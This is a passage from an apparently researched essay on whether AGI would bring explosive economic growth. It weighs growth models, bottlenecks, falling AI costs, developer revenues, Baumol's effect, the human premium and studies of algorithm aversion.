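| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 1.3 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.87 | 1.4 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 68 | 2.0 | 3.23 |

With a fixed amount, growth starts at 10% a year and falls to about 5% by the tenth year. With the cap, output still more than triples in ten years, which is extraordinary by historical standards, but growth slows as the economy approaches the cap. Neither case settles into yearly doubling. Cunningham would answer that a cap means AGI has not yet arrived, because he defines AGI as machines that can do all the work. That is consistent, but his result is then about a stronger kind of AGI than many forecasters have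 in mind.

He also assumes that potential output keeps doubling whether or not anyone uses it, although someone has to pay for the machines. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the cost of the computing and electricity needed to do one person's work at about $15,000, assuming that software became as efficient as the brain. In the fifth year of Cunningham's example, the number of AGIs rises from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion. The added AGIs would cost $24 trillion at that price, or $6 trillion if hardware prices had halved twice by then. Investors would pay this only if they expected to sell the work. If firms were slow to buy, the stock of AGIs would grow more slowly too, and the gap that his calculation depends on would be smaller.

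### Erdil and Besiroglu on what could block explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI that could replace human workers would cause explosive growth, which they define as annual world output more than 30% above its previous peak. Their main reason for thinking it might is that labour is the one major input that people cannot increase by investing. If AI did the work, an economy could invest its output in more AI workers, which would produce more output to invest.

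Growth would accelerate if the returns to this investment were high enough. In their simplest model, output is Y = A × K^β, where K stands for everything people can build, including AI workers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much output rises when K does. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns, which they estimate at 0.32 using American data. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β has to be above 0.68. If a second copy of every factory and worker would double output, β is 1, well above that threshold.

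A second model leaves out technological progress and estimates how fast the stock of AI workers could grow. At $15,000 per worker, growth would pass 30% a year if the economy saved at least a fifth of its output, roughly what Western countries save. But at $150,000, which corresponds to a high estimate of the brain's computing power, the economy would have to save all of its output to grow that fast. The case for explosive growth in this model therefore depends on hardware prices continuing to fall, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect. They also find that delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them available would reduce growth only slightly.

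They then estimate how likely each of nine obstacles is to prevent explosive growth.

| Obstacle | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reason they doubt it would |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | The gains would give governments and firms strong reasons to relax or evade the rules |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | 10–33% | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold |
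| Slow progress in automating tasks | 10–33% | Even a very large gap in the computing needed for easy and hard tasks would probably close within 40 years |
| AI that does not reliably do what people want | 10–33% | It would have to leave a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter, to people |
| Growth that the statistics miss | 10–33% | Past errors in measuring output have been small |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers could raise growth without new technology |
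| Preference for human-made goods | 1–10% | It would have to cover an implausibly large part of spending |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | 1–10% | None of them let people build more labour |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | The economy is still far from them |

If the obstacles were independent, one could multiply the chances of avoiding each. Using the middle of each range gives about a 24% chance of explosive growth, and using the low and high ends gives 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher, between 33% and 66%, because they think the obstacles are related. If large numbers of capable AI systems are good at solving problems, they will find ways around many obstacles at once. This argument applies the idea of self-integration to the whole economy.

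Erdil and Besiroglu's nine obstacles do not include the one that Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise, the time that organisations take to learn and change. The obstacle about slow automation concerns how much computing and data AI needs before it can do harder tasks. The delays in the growth models are the time it takes to build AI workers and other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the gains from automation might be spread over a long period, and that their replies to this are not decisive. They state their overall estimate once given AGI and once given near-complete automation by AI. The second version already assumes that firms have adopted AI on a huge scale, so it is little evidence of whether they would.

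Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a shorter version for general readers, lists the strongest objections as regulation, the difficulty of aligning AI with its users' intentions, and the possibility that automation takes a century or more. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that a later Epoch AI model, GATE, produces surges in growth more easily than expected. They contrast such forecasts with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American output by less than 2% over ten years. GATE is weak confirmation of the review because Epoch AI produced both.

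Erdil and Besiroglu have since said that the AI worker they believe could cause explosive growth is a long way off. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, Erdil said he expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. Erdil thinks people underestimate how much a job involves. Booking flights and hotels takes up little of a travel agent's time, for example, so a machine that books flights replaces few travel agents. By the time of the interview, the two had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and in which Patel is an investor.

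### Clancy's many small bottlenecks

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, accepts much of the theory but doubts the forecast. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), he and Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would raise the growth rate at least tenfold for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%. A decade of 20% annual growth per person would equal about 90 years of growth at the usual 2%.

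This is a much higher bar than wide use. Clancy thinks growth would very likely pick up once AI was in use throughout the economy. AI could be doing half of all knowledge work, which would close Alexander's diffusion gap, while the economy grew by 5% a year. Clancy's low probability is therefore weak evidence that firms would leave AGI unused. His account of what would slow adoption is more relevant to that question.

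He notes that machines took over much of the work of unloading ships, assembling goods and doing calculations, and the displaced workers moved to other tasks, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. He argues that growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or machines take over everything. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each did a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere at the same time. He says AI that could do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to the work around them.

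Clancy's main argument is that "a billion little bottlenecks" would keep slowing AGI as it took over tasks. Crops need time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and many professions require a licence. Some jobs also leave little record that a machine could learn from. Even with a robot body and helpful colleagues, an AGI might have to learn such a job as slowly as a human apprentice, because the work produces examples only at that speed.

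An AGI might not be able to read a firm's files and start work at once, because it may have to learn some of the work as it happens. An AGI learning one company's accounts, for example, would see only one year-end a year. But this would delay each firm by a year or two, and thousands of firms could go through it at the same time. The delays would add up to decades only if most firms waited to see how others got on before starting. Firms often do wait in this way, and even an AGI that could integrate itself perfectly would not stop them, although competition from firms that had gone first might.

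Besiroglu thinks that abundant AI labour would also shorten many of the waits. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year, researchers could design more informative experiments, and simulations could replace some trials. Clancy finds these replies speculative. He claims that different bottlenecks would hold back different sectors and that solving old problems usually creates new ones, but not that any single bottleneck would be enough.

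The two disagree about whether the obstacles have a common solution. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the obstacles as related and assume that removing one makes the others easier to remove, which would be true if more intelligence could solve them all. But if a licence, a growing season and a customer's distrust have little in common, progress on one does little for the rest. Clancy also distrusts economic models applied far outside the experience they were built to explain, because a harmless simplification may then cause errors. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Sam Hammond similarly considered Erdil and Besiroglu's review useful as a thought experiment but limited in method. Neither criticism shows that adoption would be slow, but both are reasons to put little trust in a calculation like Cunningham's once potential output is hundreds of times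 its starting level.

Clancy expects that AI would face almost no obstacles in some sectors, and that progress there might well be explosive. But he thinks that unless people wanted far more of what those sectors produced, their products would become cheap and make up only a small part of GDP. Even if every firm in such a sector used AGI for nearly all of its work, the effect on national income could still be small.

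## The view that the value of machine work would fall as it became plentiful

Clancy's argument that automated sectors would shrink to a small part of GDP assumes that their products would be cheap. The first AGI might instead cost more than the people it could replace, because developers often reach a new level of ability by using far more computing power on each task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model in a high-compute setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles that most people can solve in minutes. A shortage of chips could also keep the price above the running cost. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* points out that the price would rise if more buyers wanted AGI than the world's chips could serve, and that chip factories take years to build.

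### How fast the cost of running AI falls

Gundlach and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated what each model cost to run on benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming by multiplying the number of tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for) it used by the lowest price on offer. They estimated that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. But the cost of running the most capable models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because they were bigger and reasoned for longer.

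A firm that needs a fixed level of ability sees its price fall over time, but a firm that always buys the best model may keep paying a high price. AGI would be the best model when it first appeared, so it could start out expensive and then become cheaper quickly. Estimates of how quickly differ widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a fixed benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the score, and 40-fold for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. A later Epoch AI study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimated that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that the price per token, adjusted for ability, fell by only about 40% a year.

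The last column of the table shows how long an AGI that cost $1,000 an hour would take to match a $50 hourly wage if each rate continued.

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall | Time from $1,000 to $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | 5 to 16 months |
| Emberson and Roodman, per task | Cheapest way to reach a given performance, including how long the model reasons | 13-fold | 14 months |
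| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark | Best-value models at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 16 to 22 months |
| Zhu, per token | List prices of all the models he could match to benchmark scores | 40% | About 6 years |

Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is lower than Epoch AI's first one because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the earliest years of the market, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Zhu's figure is lower still, mainly because he wanted an index that a statistical agency could use and so covered the whole market, including models that nobody looking for the cheapest adequate one would buy.

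For an employer with a fixed job to fill, the price that matters is that of the cheapest adequate model, which favours the faster estimates. But Zhu also found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all the gain came from new models that did more for a similar price. A buyer therefore has to keep switching models to get the savings, and an insurer that tests each new model on old claims before trusting it would pay some integration cost again with each switch.

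Zhu's rate is also uncertain. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The annual fall ranges from about 29% to 59%, depending on how he treats errors in the benchmarks and whether he drops six whose questions may have leaked into training data. He found no clear trend in the cost per completed task, and withdrew an earlier result about that cost. The lack of a clear trend does not contradict Emberson and Roodman, because his data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in theirs.

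The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that progress through longer reasoning creates a lasting expense, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but has to pay for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replied that the expense may not last, since the cost of reaching a given ability falls so fast. The evidence supports this reply for any fixed level of ability, but Ord's concern still applies to the newest models, and so to AGI in its first year or two.

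Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best AI models already complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. The estimate is for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time, on the measure used by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can handle.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives two reasons to think the saving is smaller. First, METR compares models with people who have never seen the software. Someone who knows it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, which would raise the 3% to 30%. Second, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of these tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Paying for more attempts helps only with the middle group, and the buyer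 still needs someone to find out which tasks have failed.

Even a free system can cost too much to install. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, examined which jobs computer vision, software that interprets images, could do more cheaply than people. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of building and maintaining the system. Across the American economy, the study found that only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks went to work that was worth automating at the prices of the time. Even if costs halved every year, only half of the tasks would be worth automating by 2026.

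Their calculation assumed that someone had to adapt a vision model to each task. General models that accept images have since removed some of that work, and an AGI might remove much more. The bakery, like the smaller insurer, had too little work over which to spread a fixed cost.

### What buyers have paid so far

Revenue gives a minimum for what buyers are willing to pay, since they seldom keep paying for something they value at less than its price. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026). It was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). These figures come from Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator before its planned stock market listing. Quarterly figures in such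 filings are usually unaudited, although the company is legally liable for misstating them.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the third-quarter total to an unnamed person and notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. In September, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) near $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the figure came down to about $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment. According to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026), it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

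If the value of extra machine work were already falling fast, price cuts would not bring in much more business. Anthropic's figures suggest that its price cuts did, or at least that its business grew despite them. Price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet revenue rose by more than $5 billion because customers used its models more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives its net revenue retention as about 900%, which means that existing customers kept finding more work for the models and were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

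Growth has slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Competition, customers running out of uses, or a shortage of computing power could explain this. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to computing it bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. A company short of customers would have little reason to pay extra for computing.

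The sales do not seem to depend on selling answers at a loss. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises a press report, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Operating losses include the cost of research and training new models, so this one does not show that OpenAI's prices are below the cost of serving customers.

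The rental price of chips is better evidence that extra computing has kept its value. Although the Nvidia H100 dates from 2022 and newer chips are much better, its rent rose by about 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, Wiblin says, while the world's supply of AI computing was tripling every year. But some of this demand comes from developers training their next models, who may be paying based on revenue they hope to earn.

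All of this evidence concerns systems that fall short of AGI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models it tried on its own work tasks in November 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year worldwide, less than 1% of the roughly $15 trillion that American employers alone spend on their workers. Buyers clearly want this first small portion of machine work, but their spending so far is little guide to what they would pay for a hundred times as much. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the chips companies were installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for all those agents.

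### Baumol's effect and weak links

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained in the 1960s why live music kept getting more expensive. Suppose factory workers start making ten times as many shirts an hour, and wages everywhere rise tenfold as a result. A string quartet still needs four players for the same half hour, and must pay them enough to keep them from taking other jobs. A concert now costs ten times as many shirts as before. If people want concerts nearly as much as ever, spending shifts towards work that has not become more productive. This is Baumol's effect, and it can slow growth in the whole economy even while some industries improve very fast.

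In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to automation. In their model, the economy's output depends on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, and machines gradually take over more of them. Automating more tasks increases the share of spending that goes to machines, but each automated task becomes cheaper and takes a smaller share. The two effects can cancel out, so that growth and labour's share of income stay steady while machines do more and more of the work. Growth can become explosive if machines take over every task, or enough of the research that produces new ideas.

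A simple case shows how strong the effect could be. Let s be the share of tasks that machines do, A the amount of machine work on each of those tasks, and H the amount of human work on each of the others. The scale is set so that A = H = 1 gives an output of 1. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can replace another, is 0.5, output is

Y = 1/(s/A + (1 − s)/H)

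With H fixed at 1 and machines doing half of the tasks, ten units of machine work on each automated task (A = 10) give Y = 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.82. The automated tasks then account for 0.05/0.55 of all spending, or about 9%, down from half when A was 1.

| Machine work per automated task (A) | Output, s = 0.5 | Spending on automated tasks | Output, s = 0.9 | Spending on automated tasks | Output, s = 1 |
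|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 5.26 | 47% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 9.17 | 8% | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Almost nothing | 10 | Almost nothing | No limit |

The same formula gives the price buyers would pay. Suppose an hour of either kind of work is worth $50 when A = 1. When A = 10 and s = 0.5, another hour of machine work is worth only about $1.65, while another hour of human work is worth about $165. If the machines cost $5 an hour to run, nobody would supply that much machine work. It would stop growing when A reached about 5.3, where an extra hour is worth $5, and output would be about 1.7 times its starting level. Firms could then be using AGI for every task it was allowed to do and still leave many of the available copies idle.

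The ceiling of 2 applies only if the amount of human work on each remaining task stays fixed. If displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, H would double and the ceiling would rise to 4. With s = 0.9 it would rise from 10 to 100, because everyone would be working on a tenth of the tasks. These higher ceilings are possible only if displaced workers could do the remaining tasks. A claims checker might retrain as a care worker fairly soon, but would need many years to become a surgeon.

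In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated how much growth would be restrained by such "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest. They used American data to work out how much past productivity growth came from handing tasks to rapidly improving machines, then projected automation forward. In their projection, growth speeds up slowly over the next 75 years. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. These figures are based on the pace of past automation, so they do not show what would happen if a single system suddenly became able to do most of the remaining tasks.

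The elasticity of 0.5 is also an assumption, and it may be too low over long periods, because people find ways around an expensive task. Recording lets one quartet play for millions of people, many of whom now listen to recordings instead of going to concerts. The growth of AI revenue is also hard to reconcile with the simple case. If s stayed fixed, total spending on machine work would fall as it became cheaper, but Anthropic's customers spent more. Either the models are taking on new tasks quickly, which raises s, or their users can substitute machine work for other things more easily than the formula allows. Both would postpone the fall in the value of machine work.

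### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He distinguished two ways that fast progress in computing could produce very fast growth. On the demand side, consumers would shift their spending towards information goods as these became cheaper, until the fastest-improving part of the economy made up most of it. This requires demand to respond strongly to price. If the price of a good halves and people buy three times as much, its share of spending rises by half. If they buy only one and a half times as much, its share falls by a quarter, as in Baumol's effect.

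On the supply side, firms would replace workers with computers and other information capital. If capital substitutes easily for labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), owners of capital receive a growing share of income as capital accumulates. Growth then accelerates for much the same reason as in Erdil and Besiroglu's models.

Nordhaus tested the demand side by checking whether spending had moved towards the industries whose prices fell fastest, and on the whole it had not. On the supply side, he looked for several signs that the economy was approaching very fast growth, including faster productivity growth, a rising ratio of capital to output and a rising share of income for capital. He did not find most of them. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both been rising, but at the pace he measured, they would take many decades to produce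 the predicted acceleration.

His data predate large language models, so they cannot show how easily AI replaces labour now, but his tests can still be applied to future data. If AGI's value held up as it became plentiful, spending on it should keep growing as a share of the economy while its price fell. The rise in the developers' revenue is an early sign of this in one small industry. If weak links dominated, spending on AGI would peak and then shrink, even if firms used more of it every year.

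### Whether a bottleneck means that AGI has not arrived

Cunningham answers arguments about weak links by saying that AGI has not yet arrived, and he would answer a cap on potential output the same way. He suggests that Jones and other economists predict modest growth because they expect AGI to be decades away, and he would like to know why they are confident of that.

Cunningham's AGI makes s equal to 1 in the formula, and he is right that the human ceiling then disappears. But AGI that does most economically valuable work might leave s at 0.6 or 0.9, and the weak links would remain. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as AGI. Someone who accepts Cunningham's result for s = 1 can still expect modest growth for decades if the last tasks are hard to automate. The length of that period matters a great deal because most of the possible gain comes at the end. The ceiling is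 10 when machines do 90% of tasks, 100 when they do 99% and 1,000 when they do 99.9%, if human work on each remaining task is fixed.

Some limits would remain even if people did none of the work. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually hold growth back. Time could also limit growth, since some steps in research cannot begin until others have finished. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that such limits could delay very fast growth even after AI had automated research and development.

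Cunningham's definition also concerns what machines can do, whereas s is the share of tasks they do. With a system able to do every task, s would still be 0.9 if hospitals, courts or customers kept a tenth of the tasks for people. Output would then have the same ceiling as if the system could not do those tasks. His reply therefore removes only the weak links that come from a lack of ability.

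## The view that people would go on choosing and paying for people

Hospitals, courts and customers might keep some tasks for people even if machines could do all of them, because buyers may value the person as well as the result. A parent may want a human teacher for her child, and a concert audience may want to watch someone play. This preference is called the human premium, and some economists expect it to keep many people in work long after machines could replace them.

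### Imas on what would become scarce

The economist Alex Imas begins *What will be scarce?* with the example of Starbucks. Machines that could do much of its baristas' work have existed for years, and the company spent some of those years automating its cafes and cutting staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. This is weak evidence for a human premium, since a cafe can offer ceramic cups and better seats without hiring more baristas.

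Imas expects something similar across the whole economy if AI makes most goods cheap. Households would have money left over and would spend more in what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value lies in the person who provides the service. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts.

His argument depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on things with an elasticity above 1. Suppose a household's income rises from $60,000 to $240,000, and it starts out spending $6,000 on food and $6,000 on personal services. If the elasticity of food is 0.5, the household ends up spending $12,000 on it, and food's share of its income falls from 10% to 5%. If the elasticity of services is 1.5, it ends up spending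 $48,000 on them, and their share rises to 20%. An elasticity of 1.5 could not last for ever, because services would take up all of the household's income once it had grown a hundredfold.

Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, because people who get richer do not eat proportionally more. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices account for the rest. Imas therefore relies only partly on Baumol's effect, which makes services more expensive as other work becomes more productive. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

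He thinks demand for human services would be hard to satisfy, since people want things partly because others want them and cannot have them. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not get it. He and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-made print by only 21%.

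These experiments support his explanation better for art than for care. They measure what exclusivity adds to the price, not what a buyer would pay to have a person do the work. Exclusivity is not usually why patients want a nurse, and far more people work in nursing, teaching and hospitality than in art.

### Susskind's preference limits and moral limits

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. Part of his answer is comparative advantage. Leaving people idle would be a waste, so they would do the tasks where the machines' lead was smallest, though possibly for very low wages. The rest of his answer is about what buyers want and what they think is right.

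"Preference limits" apply where people would rather have a person do the work. They may find beauty in something because a human mind made it, admire a human achievement, or want empathy. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet human chess is as popular as it has been for decades. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels, which AI can already do well, from feeling it too, which he thinks would require a conscious machine. A dying patient may want company from someone who can do both.

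"Moral limits" apply where people think a person ought to do the work, as many do when the work is sentencing a defendant or firing a weapon. They might object to using a machine even if they accept that it makes better decisions.

Susskind doubts that either limit would withstand every improvement in AI. He thinks hardly anyone would insist on a human doctor however much better the machine became, and that tastes could change so far that people valued a piece of music because a machine had composed it. A moral objection would last only if it had nothing to do with results. Someone who also cared about how many patients lived would eventually accept a good enough machine.

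In the buyer's condition, a preference is a human premium of limited size, and a pure moral objection is a premium that no saving could outweigh. Distrust instead raises the expected loss from errors. A patient who insists on a human doctor because she thinks the machine will misdiagnose her should change her mind once it has a good record, but that record may make no difference if she wants a doctor who cares whether she lives.

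### Trammell's case for human work, and against it

Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), first shows that even a mild taste for human work could have a large effect. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give this consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so the consumer could live very well without human work. But each further machine-made good adds less than the one before. If prices reflect what the last unit adds, a larger share of spending goes to human work as machine-made goods become plentiful. The table keeps human work fixed at L = 1.

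| Machine-made goods (K) | Satisfaction from a further unit of machine-made goods | Satisfaction from a further unit of human work | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Trammell thinks standard growth models understate this possibility. They usually treat consumer goods and new machines as a single kind of output, and they assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way.

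He nevertheless expects workers' share of income to fall towards zero in the long run. Other things would also stay scarce, including minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, slightly more than all arts, entertainment and recreation. Armies, litigants and advertisers also spend to outdo their rivals, so extra machines may not quickly lose their value to them.

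Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell says there are films he would pay not to watch, because he has better things to do. People who prefer a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even for free. If machines offered much better entertainment, an evening at a human performance would mean giving up more, and the human premium could disappear even if people still liked watching other people.

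His other main objection is that the formula caps the satisfaction from machine-made goods at 10, while inventions keep raising that maximum. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs. Today hardly any spending goes on songs, largely because people invented cars, telephones and many other things. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola had over 50% of the American soda market in 1940 and has under 20% today, because other companies kept inventing drinks.

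Trammell put this objection to Imas in the comments under Imas's essay. He wrote that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages, yet people are now hundreds of times richer and spend almost nothing on human performers. Imas replied that performers are far too narrow a category, because he also means education, care and hospitality. He added that rich people today, unlike medieval consumers, can choose highly automated substitutes for human services, and they still lean towards the human ones. Trammell answered that they do so only because nobody has yet invented the goods they would prefer. Imas eventually accepted that their questions overlapped and that they disagreed about whether new goods would outweigh the move towards human services.

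The disagreement is about why people now pay for teachers and nurses. Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in the relational sector, but until recently no machine could do most of what a nurse does. Spending on nurses therefore shows how much people want nursing, but it is little evidence of whether they want a human to do it. Where a good substitute has existed for a long time, the human version has usually kept a small and expensive part of the market. People spend much more on films than on live theatre, for example, although a theatre ticket often costs more.

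### Whether people could keep their jobs while AGI was widely used

If Imas is right about jobs, AGI would still be widely used. In his argument, households become rich enough to buy more human services only because machines produce nearly everything else cheaply. Farming has already gone through a similar change. Tractors and other machines do most of the work on American farms, and most people have jobs in other sectors.

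The same could happen within a single job. Suppose a teacher works 45 hours a week and spends 20 of them with pupils. If an AGI took over the other 25 hours of planning, marking and paperwork, the school might still employ all its teachers and give each a smaller class. Imas expects many service jobs to change in this way, with the personal part becoming the main thing people pay for.

A human premium would leave AGI little used only if buyers wanted people for most tasks, including those they never see. An insurance customer may care who answers the telephone but will seldom know who checked the claim. Firms also buy a great deal from other firms, and a manufacturer that orders a tax return or software has little reason to pay extra for a human author unless it trusts the work more. Many of Imas's examples, such as childcare, nursing and serving coffee, are not mainly knowledge work, so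 people could keep all of those jobs while AI took over half of knowledge-work jobs and closed Alexander's diffusion gap.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, popularised its title as a name for distrust of machine judgement. In five experiments, participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a person. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

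Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A likely reason the two sets of experiments differ is that Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes.

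*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) has since pooled 442 results from 163 such studies, with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for personal treatment, and they favoured humans otherwise. When both conditions held, the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations in AI's favour. If people's responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of those judging the AI would have responded more favourably than the average person judging a human. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as tasks where people tended to prefer AI.

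A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people across two decades of consumer research. It found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, also a small effect. Zehnle and her co-authors think that this aversion depends on context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, by Li, Lai and Wang (2025), pooled 287 results from over 119,000 people and found that acceptance depended on the AI's capability, role and breadth of expertise, and on how humanlike it seemed.

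Some of this aversion should fade with AGI. If people came to believe that AGI was more capable than a person, one of the two conditions for preferring AI would hold almost everywhere. The need for personal treatment might last longer, although an AGI that had read a patient's whole medical history could seem more personal than a doctor with only ten minutes. But people would first have to believe that AGI was better, and Dietvorst's results suggest that a few visible mistakes could delay that belief for years.

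### What buyers pay when they know who made something

Surveys suggest that people would pay a large premium for creative work made by humans. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for work by a person than for work by AI, though they did not have to spend any money when they answered.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the premium with real money. They recruited 296 Americans online and 180 people with creative jobs, including game developers, to design small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI also designed games on its own, with a single idea and no chance to test the result. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version of it. The payment rule gave them no reason to understate or exaggerate.

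In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. Another 549 people, who only bought games, also preferred the AI's games to the professionals' games. They rated the AI's games as more creative too, although one might expect people to have an advantage in creativity.

Knowing who had designed a game made hardly any difference to what buyers paid. Across the studies, AI games fetched 6.8 cents more than human games when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers had noticed the labels, as they recalled the designer of 92.8% of the games. Without labels, they could not tell who had designed a game, and gave AI games a 59% chance of being human-designed and human games 58%.

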